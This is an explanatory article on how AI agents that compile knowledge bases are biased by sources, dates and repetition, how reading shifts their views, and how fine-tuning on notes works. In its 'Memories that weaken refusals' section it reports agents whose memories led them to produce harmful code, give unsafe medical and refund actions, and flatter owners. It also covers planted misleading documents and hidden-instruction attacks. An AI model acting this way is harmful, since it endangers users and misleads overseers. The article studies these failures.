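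The most current evidence comes from *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of results where one met all the same requirements as the other plus one more, and counted the cases in which the agent chose only one of the two:

| Where the two results came from | How often the agent chose the worse one |
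|---|---|
| Worse one from a preferred site, better one from an avoided site | 68% |
| Both from neutral sites | 19% |
| Worse one from an avoided site, better one from a preferred site | 2% |

These figures are medians, and the comparison alone can't rule out other differences between the sites. So Song and colleagues also swapped the site names on results that met the same requirements. For research papers, which are closest to what a knowledge base collects, agents chose the same item 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a preferred name. The effect was larger for shopping, at 19 to 65 points.

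Another experiment suggests how such preferences might arise. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and in 80% of the training pairs they put the name of one invented shop on the better product. The models learned to use the name as a shortcut, and afterwards chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases even when the products were equally good. Missing information may encourage reliance on the name, because adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested.

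### Publication dates

A recent date can also make a model rank a passage higher. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text, then had seven models rank them by relevance. All seven moved newer-looking passages up. In the top half of the ranking, the average date became newer by four to five months with the least affected model and by more than a year with the most affected. In a separate test with pairs of passages, adding dates reversed more than a quarter of the most affected model's choices.

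Favouring the newer source makes sense for software settings and drug guidelines, but not for a mathematical proof or an eyewitness account. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a document no longer applies by changing only the date of the question. Dates alone helped little, but larger models did much better when the documents stated the period for which they were valid. An agent can therefore note that a setting applies to version 12, not only that the manual dates from 2024.

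### Why a copy adds nothing

When several sources agree, a claim becomes more likely, provided they are independent. The strength of a source can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. For independent sources:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × first ratio × second ratio

Suppose a claim about a database's default setting has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Two manuals state it, and each is four times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 4). If their writers tested the setting separately, the odds rise to 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

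If the second author copied the first, the second manual would contain the claim whether or not it was true, so its ratio is 1. The odds are then 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, which is even, or 50%. An agent that mistakes the copy for independent evidence will be 80% confident when it should be 50%. With two copies, its confidence would rise to 94%, although neither copy adds evidence.

Many sources are only partly independent, and even some copying removes much of the value of their agreement. Suppose the second author tests half the settings and copies the rest from the first manual. Suppose also that an author who tests a setting makes the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the first manual makes the claim, the second will repeat it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.5, and the chance that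 the claim is true rises to 60%.

Models don't follow this arithmetic well. Schuster and colleagues gave them one table from a government body and two copies of a conflicting table from social media. All 13 models switched to the repeated version. Their answers shifted by an average of 34 percentage points when the copies came from two different accounts, and 30 points when both came from the same account. When the researchers listed both accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

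Instructions to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced it by up to 79% in one small model. A compiled wiki may offer some protection without any training, because a page can state a claim once and list its sources, much like the single table. The list still has to show which sources copied from others.

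Longer texts give a more mixed result. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave four models web passages that contradicted their initial answers to disputed questions. Different passages changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and rewordings of a single passage changed it in 70% to 77%. But when an answer changed, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different passages or 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. Repetition is clearly persuasive, but these figures don't show that another rewording is more persuasive than a new source.

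Asking a model which source influenced it most is an unreliable way to find out. Naphade removed passages one at a time to find which had the most influence on Llama 3.1 70B, then compared the results with the model's own account. The two matched on 26% of 200 questions, while guessing would have matched on about 11%, since each question had about nine passages.

### Encyclopedias, books and videos written by AI

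Copies are harder to recognise when AI writes them, because a model can easily reword a text completely. The best-documented case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. AI writes all its articles, and readers can only request changes.

In January 2026, the Guardian found that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, sometimes cited Grokipedia. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* reports that it did so mostly on less common subjects. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* gives as examples the Iranian government's links to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and the British historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Grokipedia also appeared in Claude's answers, and that critics had already found inaccuracies in it, such as a claim that pornography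 contributed to the AIDS crisis. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints, shows its citations and filters out sources with low credibility, according to Herter's (2026) *Elon Musk's Grokipedia used as source in ChatGPT answers*.

These reports show that it happened, but not how often, or how many of the cited claims were false. It could do the most damage on obscure subjects, because there are few other sources to compare and the model itself has little information about them.

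An AI encyclopedia's agreement is also weak evidence that another AI is right. Developers train different models on much of the same web text, which Khan and colleagues suggest may explain why the models favour the same publishers. If an agent drafts a note from memory and an AI encyclopedia agrees with it, both models may have learned the same error from the same page.

An agent can recognise Grokipedia by name and exclude it, but a book or video may have no such label. For example, someone could have a model turn a Wikipedia article into a script and a synthetic voice read it over stock pictures. The transcript would look like any other lecture, and an agent that also had the article would count two sources, or three if it had a handbook written from the same article. Impact of Social Sciences' *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) similarly criticises AI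 summaries in general for hiding where their information came from, whereas Wikipedia's references let a reader check.

AI authorship alone doesn't make a source worthless. A researcher may use a model to write up her own measurements, while a human author may copy everything from one old textbook. The agent needs to find out where each claim came from. If an author gives no references for a checkable fact, the agent has little reason to count the book as separate evidence.

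### Text planted for agents to find

Some people publish false or self-serving text hoping that agents will collect it. A company may want its product recommended, or a political group may want its version of events repeated. A knowledge base is an attractive target because the agent can store the claim in a note and use it again long after the original page is gone.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, with documents that supported false conclusions. In their reports, the agents sometimes endorsed these conclusions. How often depended on how authoritative the document seemed and how its author presented it. Defences applied before and after the research helped but didn't completely stop the agents from endorsing false conclusions.

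Search rank and additional documents had little influence in this study, although order and repetition had an effect in the shorter tests. One convincing document may be enough to mislead an agent during a long investigation, so counting sources may not protect it. When the researchers had models check the documents separately, the models consistently recognised them as misleading. This suggests having a separate model check each new source before the agent writes a note, because the agent may miss problems while working on a larger task.

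### Curated lists and source ratings

Wan and colleagues suggest the simpler protection of searching only sources known to be trustworthy. This would exclude much planted text and many AI-written books. It also gives the agent information that the text can't provide about the expertise of whoever wrote a work and how it was checked. A person can also inspect a list of approved publishers far more easily than a model's hidden preferences.

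Any list also excludes good sources. Suppose 60 of 100 available books are reliable, and a list admits 45 of those and 5 of the others. The share of reliable books rises from 60% to 90%, but the agent loses a quarter of the reliable ones. These losses are unlikely to be random, because ratings favour established publishers. A list will tend to miss new work, self-published manuals, sources in less widely spoken languages and talks by practitioners who never write books. It also doesn't solve the problem of copies, since a list of reputable newspapers can contain ten reports that all rely on one news agency.

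Ratings also affect which viewpoints enter the knowledge base. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account. Who counts as reliable can itself be a political dispute. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes the fight over Wikipedia's source rules, in which co-founder Larry Sanger has argued for treating The Epoch Times as reliable. She points out that whoever controls those rules influences what machines, and then people, learn. A narrow list of trusted sources could make an agent's answers on contested questions more one-sided.

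An owner can reduce these drawbacks by using ratings to decide what the agent reads first, without banning other sources. The agent can label claims from unrated sources when it stores them, and a person can choose some sources from outside the list, since the agent would probably apply its usual preferences. The rules should also give specific criteria. Telling models not to be biased had little effect in Khan's news test, but in a separate test, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. For a technical wiki, a specific rule would be to prefer the official manual for the installed version, and to accept a blog post that contradicts it only if the author shows the test.

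## How reading changes what the system says and does

An agent's notes may affect its opinions and actions as well as the facts it gives. After summarising a book against rent control, it may answer differently when a user asks its opinion of rent control, or choose a different policy when it has to act.

### What counts as a model's belief

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) say that a model believes a claim to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps to predict its behaviour. They add that these may be only "quasi-beliefs", the philosopher David Chalmers's term for states that explain some of what beliefs explain but are not necessarily beliefs in the human sense.

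In an agent with a knowledge base, one could look for a belief in what the agent states, what it does, what its notes contain or what its weights encode, and these can disagree. Suppose an agent writes in its notes on the rent control book that rent control reduces the supply of housing, without attributing the claim to the author. When a user asks, the agent says it supports rent control, but when it drafts a housing plan for a town, it leaves rent control out. A fresh copy of the same model, without the notes, supports rent control and puts it in the plan. The functional definition doesn't settle which of these is the real belief, but it does imply that the agent's last housing plan is a better guide to its next one than its stated opinion is.

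A model's political leaning is hardest to identify from its weights. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers its weights produce as it processes a text. One direction in these numbers separated Republican from Democratic text, and strengthening or removing it while the model was writing reversed some of the model's stances. But a model would need something similar just to recognise a partisan speech, so finding this direction doesn't show which side the model takes.

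### The same answer with less behind it

Even two states that give the same answer can differ in how firmly they hold it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses, where the correct answer is known. For someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is and sees k heads in n tosses:

chance of heads on the next toss = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50%. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%, because the second is based on more tosses.

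The researchers gave models either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary with the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence, so 16 new tosses should change an estimate based on either one by the same amount. In four of the six models given this test, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when it was based on the summary. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far when it was based on the record. Among current commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both almost correctly. Three of the open models also weighed both almost correctly when they wrote out the counts before answering.

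A note in a knowledge base resembles the summary. An agent that has condensed a chapter on 30 drug trials into "the drug works" may answer correctly at first, but then abandon the claim too easily or defend it too stubbornly when it reads the next trial. Li and colleagues did not test external memory, and evidence in books is much messier than coin tosses. Still, a note that records the number and size of the trials at least lets the agent weigh the earlier evidence against the new trial.

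### Drift, revision and the persuasive book

A change of view is a revision if new evidence justifies it and drift if nothing does. A single pair of before-and-after answers can't show which of the two occurred, because the difference lies in the reasons for the change. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has a separate set of tests for whether a model changes its view because of evidence or because of pressure in a conversation.

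If the book against rent control is very persuasive, that alone is weak evidence, because a skilled advocate could write a persuasive book for either side. The agent should change its view in response to particulars, such as a study it hadn't seen or a flaw in an argument it had relied on, while allowing for the author having chosen them to support a case. It should also separate factual questions from questions of value. A study may show that rent control reduces building, but it can't settle how much protection tenants deserve.

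A model's training data probably includes the arguments of a famous book such as *Capital* many times over, so reading the book gives the model little new evidence. Some change in what it says or does could still be reasonable, since the full argument may be better than the fragments and summaries it learned from.

Some changes are clearly drift. If an agent reads one book for rent control and one against, and its final view depends on which it read last, that is drift, because reading order isn't evidence about rent control. It is also drift if a book changes the agent's view on a subject the book has no bearing on.

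After reading, the agent should be able to say how its view changed, which passage changed it and how a critic would reply. If it can't name a passage, it should keep its earlier view and report the new one as the author's.

### Fourteen political texts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on reading, reported in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked six models whether they supported or opposed 51 political positions, on subjects from gun control to a ban on TikTok. Each model then read one of 14 texts and answered the same questions again. Seven texts were on the conservative side, including Machiavelli's *The Prince* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven were on the progressive side, including Marx's *Capital* and a speech by Bernie Sanders. The researchers cut off long texts at 80,000 words.

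The models also had to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the text, which makes the task similar to ingestion. But they still had the text in their context when they answered, whereas a wiki agent would usually have only its notes. In a second condition, called "research", an agent searched the web for material about the same works and summarised what it found.

To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the models tasks in which an action implied a political position, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side the action supported. The table shows how often answers and actions changed:

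| Model | Stated view, after reading | Stated view, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

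In every model, stated views changed less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write short summaries instead of loading whole books. If that explains the difference, an agent that answers from brief notes may change its stated views less than one that has the whole book in its context. Actions, however, changed almost as often after research as after reading.

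The figures for actions are hard to trust. In one task, an agent at a border checkpoint had to approve or deny entry to a traveller with missing documents. It denied entry, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official who did not want stricter rules might do the same. Gemini's actions changed in 23% to 33% of tasks after each of the 14 texts, which looks more like frequent variation in its choices than a response to what it read.

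The researchers also had the models read 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive books. The models' stated views generally changed more as they read more of the conservative books, but changed early or hardly at all with the progressive ones. The researchers picked books that had already produced visible changes, so the effect of length may be weaker for an average book.

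GPT-5 changed its answers much more after conversation than after reading. It changed 54.7% of them after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, compared with 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The reading test used different questions, so the effects of conversation and reading can be compared only roughly.

### How often answers change with no reading

A model's output is partly random, so some answers would change if a researcher asked the same question twice. Geng and colleagues tested whether the changes after reading were greater than zero, but did not compare them with the changes in a model that had read nothing. Their percentages therefore include an unknown amount of this random variation.

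Two later studies suggest how much a model's answers could vary between runs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models the same 42 questions about human nature, truth and the world ten times. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the questions, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, and on a second attempt it named a different party for 15% of them. Both studies used other questions, often with more than two possible answers, so answers to a support-or-oppose question might vary less.

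The useful figure is the difference:

change due to reading ≈ change after reading − change on asking again without reading

If the second term were 13%, reading would account for only about 5 points of Claude Sonnet 4's 18.4% and almost none of the change in GPT-5 or Gemini. But Grok changed 47% of its answers after reading *The Conservative Mind*, and reading would account for 34 points of that.

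Direction is better evidence than frequency, because random variation should move answers both ways about equally. Geng and colleagues also had four of the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and measured how far each rating moved away from the model's original side. These are the averages of their results for the seven texts on each side:

| Model | Answers changed, conservative texts | Answers changed, progressive texts | Rating moved, conservative texts | Rating moved, progressive texts |
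|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | 6.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | 13.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | 6.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | 37.4 points | −0.2 points |

Conservative texts clearly changed Grok's views, and probably Claude's. After progressive texts, Grok changed a fifth of its answers, but its ratings hardly moved on average. The changes could be random variation, or some ratings may have moved away from the side they started on while others moved further toward it. The researchers suggest that conservative texts had more effect because the models mostly started with progressive answers, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

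The results for GPT-5 are also inconsistent. Its average change after reading is 13.5% in the paper's main results, 10.4% when averaged across the individual texts, and 5.3% in the statistical tests, which seem to use 39 of the 51 positions.

### Whether such a shift is a fault

The argument that these shifts are a fault can be set out in four steps:

1. The model's view moved.
2. What it read did not justify the move.
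3. Nobody told the user.
4. Therefore the user is relying on a view that changed for no good reason, without knowing it.

The evidence that views changed is strong for Grok and much weaker for GPT-5, but even a real change in answers may not be a change of view. A model that has just summarised a book may answer the next question with the book's position rather than its own, as a student might in an exam. A question that clearly separates the model's view from the author's would help to rule this out.

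It is much harder to show that the reading didn't justify the change, at least on contested political questions. There is no agreed answer to compare the model's new view with, and its original view isn't a reliable baseline, since it came from training and may have been one-sided. Someone who considers models too progressive could see the shift after Kirk's book as a correction rather than drift, and the percentages are consistent with either view.

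Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the books caused the shifts. When they blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each political question, Grok still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after conservative texts, compared with 90% for the full texts. The test used only ten questions, on which Grok was unusually changeable. They conclude that a book's general framing matters more than specific information. But Grok also changed 77% of its answers when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so a few sentences had nearly as much effect as the full text. The same argument also appears in many places in a long book, so blanking out 200 sentences may leave most of it intact.

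A more promising approach is to test whether models respond to things that can't be evidence, such as a question's wording or the user's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced politically loaded terms in a question without changing what it asked. Open models switched sides in 16.9% of cases and closed models in 4.2%. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models adopted the views of left-leaning users more readily than those of right-leaning users. A user's politics still made a difference when the researchers varied it independently of the position being argued.

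These results show that models can change sides without a reason, but they don't show that any particular change after reading a book was unjustified. A direct test would give a model two opposing books in both orders, or two versions of one book with the same rhetoric but different evidence. A model that revises its views properly would respond to the evidence and ignore the order. Errors are easier to identify on factual subjects than on political ones, for example when an agent adopts a wrong dose from a medical book over a correct one.

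A user who asks a question only once has no earlier answer to compare. The owner of a wiki has more to check, because the log lists the books the agent has read and the agent's answers cite pages. Asking the agent what influenced it is less useful, since Naphade found that a model correctly identified its most influential source only about a quarter of the time. The owner could instead keep a short list of questions and ask the agent each one several times, with and without the notes. A consistent difference deserves an explanation even if the new view is better.

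### Stored preferences that leak into other tasks

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that the reading experiment lacks. It compares memories that reveal a user's preference with neutral memories of similar length and detail, though these memories are stored facts about the user, not notes on books. In one case, the memory recorded that the user liked to skim novels. When the agent then had to merge a company's product catalogue, it chose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

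Across 105 such scenarios, the eight models made between 38% and 83% of the critical settings worse when the memories revealed a preference, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The higher figures describe the worst case, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make the effect as strong as possible. Some of the effect came from words that appeared in both the memories and the list of settings, such as "quick". When the researchers moved the memories to unrelated scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

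The effect persisted when separate memory software selected what to store. This software often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general instruction. A wiki could lose the attribution to an author in the same way, if "Kirk argues that change should be slow" became "change should be slow" on a page that the agent consults about software upgrades.

Newer models also answer questions differently after reading their own conversations. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had copies of six models exchange 60 messages on any topic, then gave each model surveys with the conversation still in its context. The models described the world as safer and better than they had before the conversation, and more of their answers changed than when they received only the conversation's opening instruction. Because the models wrote the conversations themselves, these texts are closer to saved answers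 than to books.

### Memories that weaken refusals

Accumulated notes can also change how an agent behaves when safety is at stake. Lam and colleagues use the term goal drift for when biases in an agent's memory lead it away from its original instructions. Shao, Ren and colleagues call harmful changes of this kind misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). Their memory experiments, like those on consolidation, used notes on an agent's own past tasks.

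In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers compared the notes with an empty memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the change or whether any long text about completing coding tasks would have done the same.

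In the other experiment, the memory recorded how users had rated the agent's past actions. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance where the highest-rated past action was wrong for the new request. For example, a service agent whose refunds had earned high ratings might offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In a medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memories.

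The change can also be sudden. In one simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it got worse. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The timing means little because this was a single run with ten test questions at each check, but the result shows why checking an agent once after setup isn't enough.

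A 2026 follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues), repeated the ratings test on 11 newer models. It comes from the same laboratory as the 2025 study and shares several authors with it, so it isn't an independent replication. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers, with or without the memories. For the other ten models, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 14% without memories to 73% with them. The rise was steepest in customer service, where all ten went from 10% or less to at least 90%. In sales, these models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases even without memories, whereas the 2025 study found no unsafe answers without memories in any field. The new study used only Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the answers, while the earlier one also used a human judge, which may explain some of the difference.

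Telling agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves helped only partly. In the first study, it raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the second, it lowered the ten models' average rate of unsafe answers from 73% to about 59%. GPT-5.2 stopped giving unsafe answers in sales but still gave them in every customer service case. Two models got worse in sales.

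A library of books contains no customer ratings, so an agent wouldn't learn this lesson from reading it. But if a wiki's log records which answers the owner praised or saved, it contains something similar, and an agent that rereads the log might learn to write what the owner likes to hear.

### Taking on an author's values

The closest evidence on character comes from a study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, who ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. The agents used OpenClaw, software that stores an agent's core instructions and description of itself in a file called SOUL, which the agent can rewrite. Some models left the file almost unchanged after reading the posts, while MiniMax-M2.1 changed it extensively. Agents whose file began with strict safety rules mostly kept it as it was.

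The researchers then gave a file that MiniMax had rewritten to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that used instructions hidden in web pages. All four resisted slightly better than with the original file. The success rate of the attacks fell from 53% to 33% for the weakest model and from 3% to zero for the strongest. The likely reason is that the agents had been reading a forum where about a third of the most popular posts were about safety. A forum full of posts praising recklessness might have had the opposite effect, but the researchers did not test this.

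This shows that an agent can turn what it reads into lasting instructions for itself, and that another model will act on them. It is weaker evidence about books, because the agents read many short posts by many writers. The safety test also covered only one kind of attack.

Geng and colleagues showed that a single author can shift a model's stated positions, but they didn't measure whether the model also picked up the author's tone, priorities or way of arguing. They asked their questions immediately after the reading, so they leave open how long the effect lasts. Unless someone trains the model further, a book can influence a later conversation only through text that the agent loads again. If the notes attribute each opinion to its author, the agent can report the opinion without adopting it. After training on a text, the model can be influenced by it without loading it again, and *Training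 language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives evidence that training can change beliefs that the text never states outright.

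## What happens when a model is trained on its own notes

An agent that relies on notes has to load them again in every new conversation. Fine-tuning removes that need by changing the model's weights. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After enough adjustments, the model can answer questions about a book without any of the book in its context window.

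Most of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The weights form large tables of numbers. For each table W₀ that it modifies, LoRA trains two much thinner tables, B and A, and adds their product:

new weights = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r determines how thin B and A are, and α determines how strongly they affect the model. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000.

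Errors are harder to remove from a model's weights than from a wiki. The owner could restore weights saved before the training, but would lose whatever the model learned afterwards. *Microfitting* (Ryan, Devine and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by training a separate adapter for each document, which an organisation can delete or replace without changing the others. However, ten documents share each training run, so one may influence the adapters of the other nine. The system also loads each document along with its adapter, so the adapter improves how the model uses the text but doesn't replace it.

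### Turning a source into study material

Fine-tuning a model on an unaltered text teaches it little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) tested this using questions about short passages. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages, and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the relevant passage. When the model first listed some of the passage's implications and then trained on both the passage and the list, it answered 39.7% correctly.

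Their system, SEAL, teaches the model to write more useful lists:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five different lists of implications.
2. Software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software trains the original model to write more lists like the one that produced the best answers.

Two rounds of this, with 50 passages each, raised accuracy to 47.0%. The researchers also trained the model on 200 passages together:

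| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's own lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Lists by the model after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A small model learned to write study material as useful to it as GPT-4.1's, though it still got more than half the questions wrong. The method also needs questions with known answers for every training passage, which a personal library doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write the questions too. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 500 lists in two rounds one at a time would take four to six hours.

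*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method without the reward loop. The model reads a document and proposes several ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or relating a new fact to a familiar one. It then applies each strategy separately to produce varied texts about the document. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of this material and asked it 3,449 obscure questions with answers on Wikipedia. It answered 66% correctly, compared with 16% after repeated training on the articles, 26% after training on paraphrases and 48% after training on questions and answers.

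The same model also scored 66% with the right article in its context, so training worked as well as reading on these questions. On questions about company accounts, which often require calculation or reasoning, it scored 27% after training and 44% with the documents in context.

Lin and colleagues found that Active Reading did better than question-and-answer material even though its texts contained slightly fewer of the answers. Its texts were also much more varied, and the researchers suspect that this explains the better result. If so, a compiled wiki is a poor training set as it stands, because it ideally states each fact once and in one style. A model would first have to expand every page into many different texts. *EVE* (2026) describes a project that used Active Reading this way to train a model on Earth observation.

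The method becomes harder to apply as the library grows. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by making each weight adjustment much larger and mixing in a lot of ordinary training text. They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8B model answered 23.5% of a broader set of obscure questions, up from 7.3% and better than a Llama model 50 times its size. That is impressive for a small model, but someone using it in place of a library would still get wrong answers about three-quarters of the time.

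### Training compared with looking things up

Until recently, models trained on study material generally did worse than RAG. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that four existing methods, including Active Reading, stopped improving before they matched RAG. Their method mixes equal parts questions and answers and Active Reading texts, both written by a 70B model. An 8B model trained on this mixture correctly answered 67.0% of questions about 265 stories, which they describe as a relative gain of 2.6% over RAG, or less than two percentage points.

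Writing each text around a specific question increased the relative gain further, to 4.4%. With this change, training beat RAG in five of six combinations of model and subject. But combining the trained models with RAG worked better still, with an average relative gain of 9.1% over RAG alone, so the best system still keeps the sources and searches them.

The gains also required a lot of generated text. The researchers produced up to 700 million tokens from stories that averaged about 6,000 tokens each, or about 440 tokens for every original one. Larger models need less text to match RAG. The researchers estimate about 100 times the original text for a 14B model and about 800 times for a 1.7B model. Generating that much text could make sense for a stable collection that thousands of people consult, but it makes much less sense for a wiki that gains a few articles every morning.

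Studies disagree on whether a model learns best from its own notes. Han and colleagues got much better results with texts written by a larger model. Lin and colleagues found the opposite. Their 8B model scored 66% after training on its own material and 62% after training on a 70B model's. They suggest that a model may learn more easily from text close to what it already understands.

### What the model forgets

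New training can damage what a model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting matters most for an agent that fine-tunes after every new book. Zweiger and colleagues found that accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as SEAL processed new ones, though it didn't collapse completely.

A later test was less encouraging. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100 passages one after another. Their system, SCoL, has the model choose which of its layers to change for each passage. During training, it rewards choices that help with the new passage and penalises those that harm answers about earlier ones:

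reward = accuracy on the new passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's method | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty clearly helps, but even with it, the model ended up answering fewer questions about the passages correctly than a model that had never seen them. SEAL's very low result comes from a competing team's version of the method, and its developers hadn't trained it to remember earlier passages.

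Another method for limiting forgetting is self-distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked example, in its context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this taught a model new facts and skills with much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method and found that it caused more forgetting than an established form of reinforcement learning and sometimes collapsed. The model and its copy reinforced each other's quirks. Self-distillation seems to depend on a reliable teacher, and a model that has misread a book is an unreliable one.

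Another method adds a separate memory to the model and changes only the parts of that memory that the new text uses most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that this taught new facts with far less forgetting than LoRA. Gupta, Shah and colleagues rebuilt the method on a very small model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). The model's score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of their original values. LoRA raised the exam score more but also caused more forgetting.

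*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) tested training on notes about an agent's own past tasks. Detailed notes helped in the first round, but the model later became worse than it had been without training. The benefits of training on general principles lasted better. Zhang's team found the reverse when agents only read their notes, and raw records worked better. Training on detailed notes probably failed because 94% of them contained names or phrases specific to one task, which are useless for the next. In notes on a book, those names may be what the owner wants the model to remember, so this result is a poor reason to train on general principles instead.

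### Model collapse with a bell curve

Model collapse can happen when each model learns from text that an earlier model generated, even if the subject never changes. It differs from forgetting, which happens when new material displaces old.

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose a model learns about people's heights from M measurements by calculating their mean and their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. It then generates M heights from the resulting bell curve, and the next model learns only from those. If each model calculates the variance by dividing by M, then:

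expected variance after n rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ
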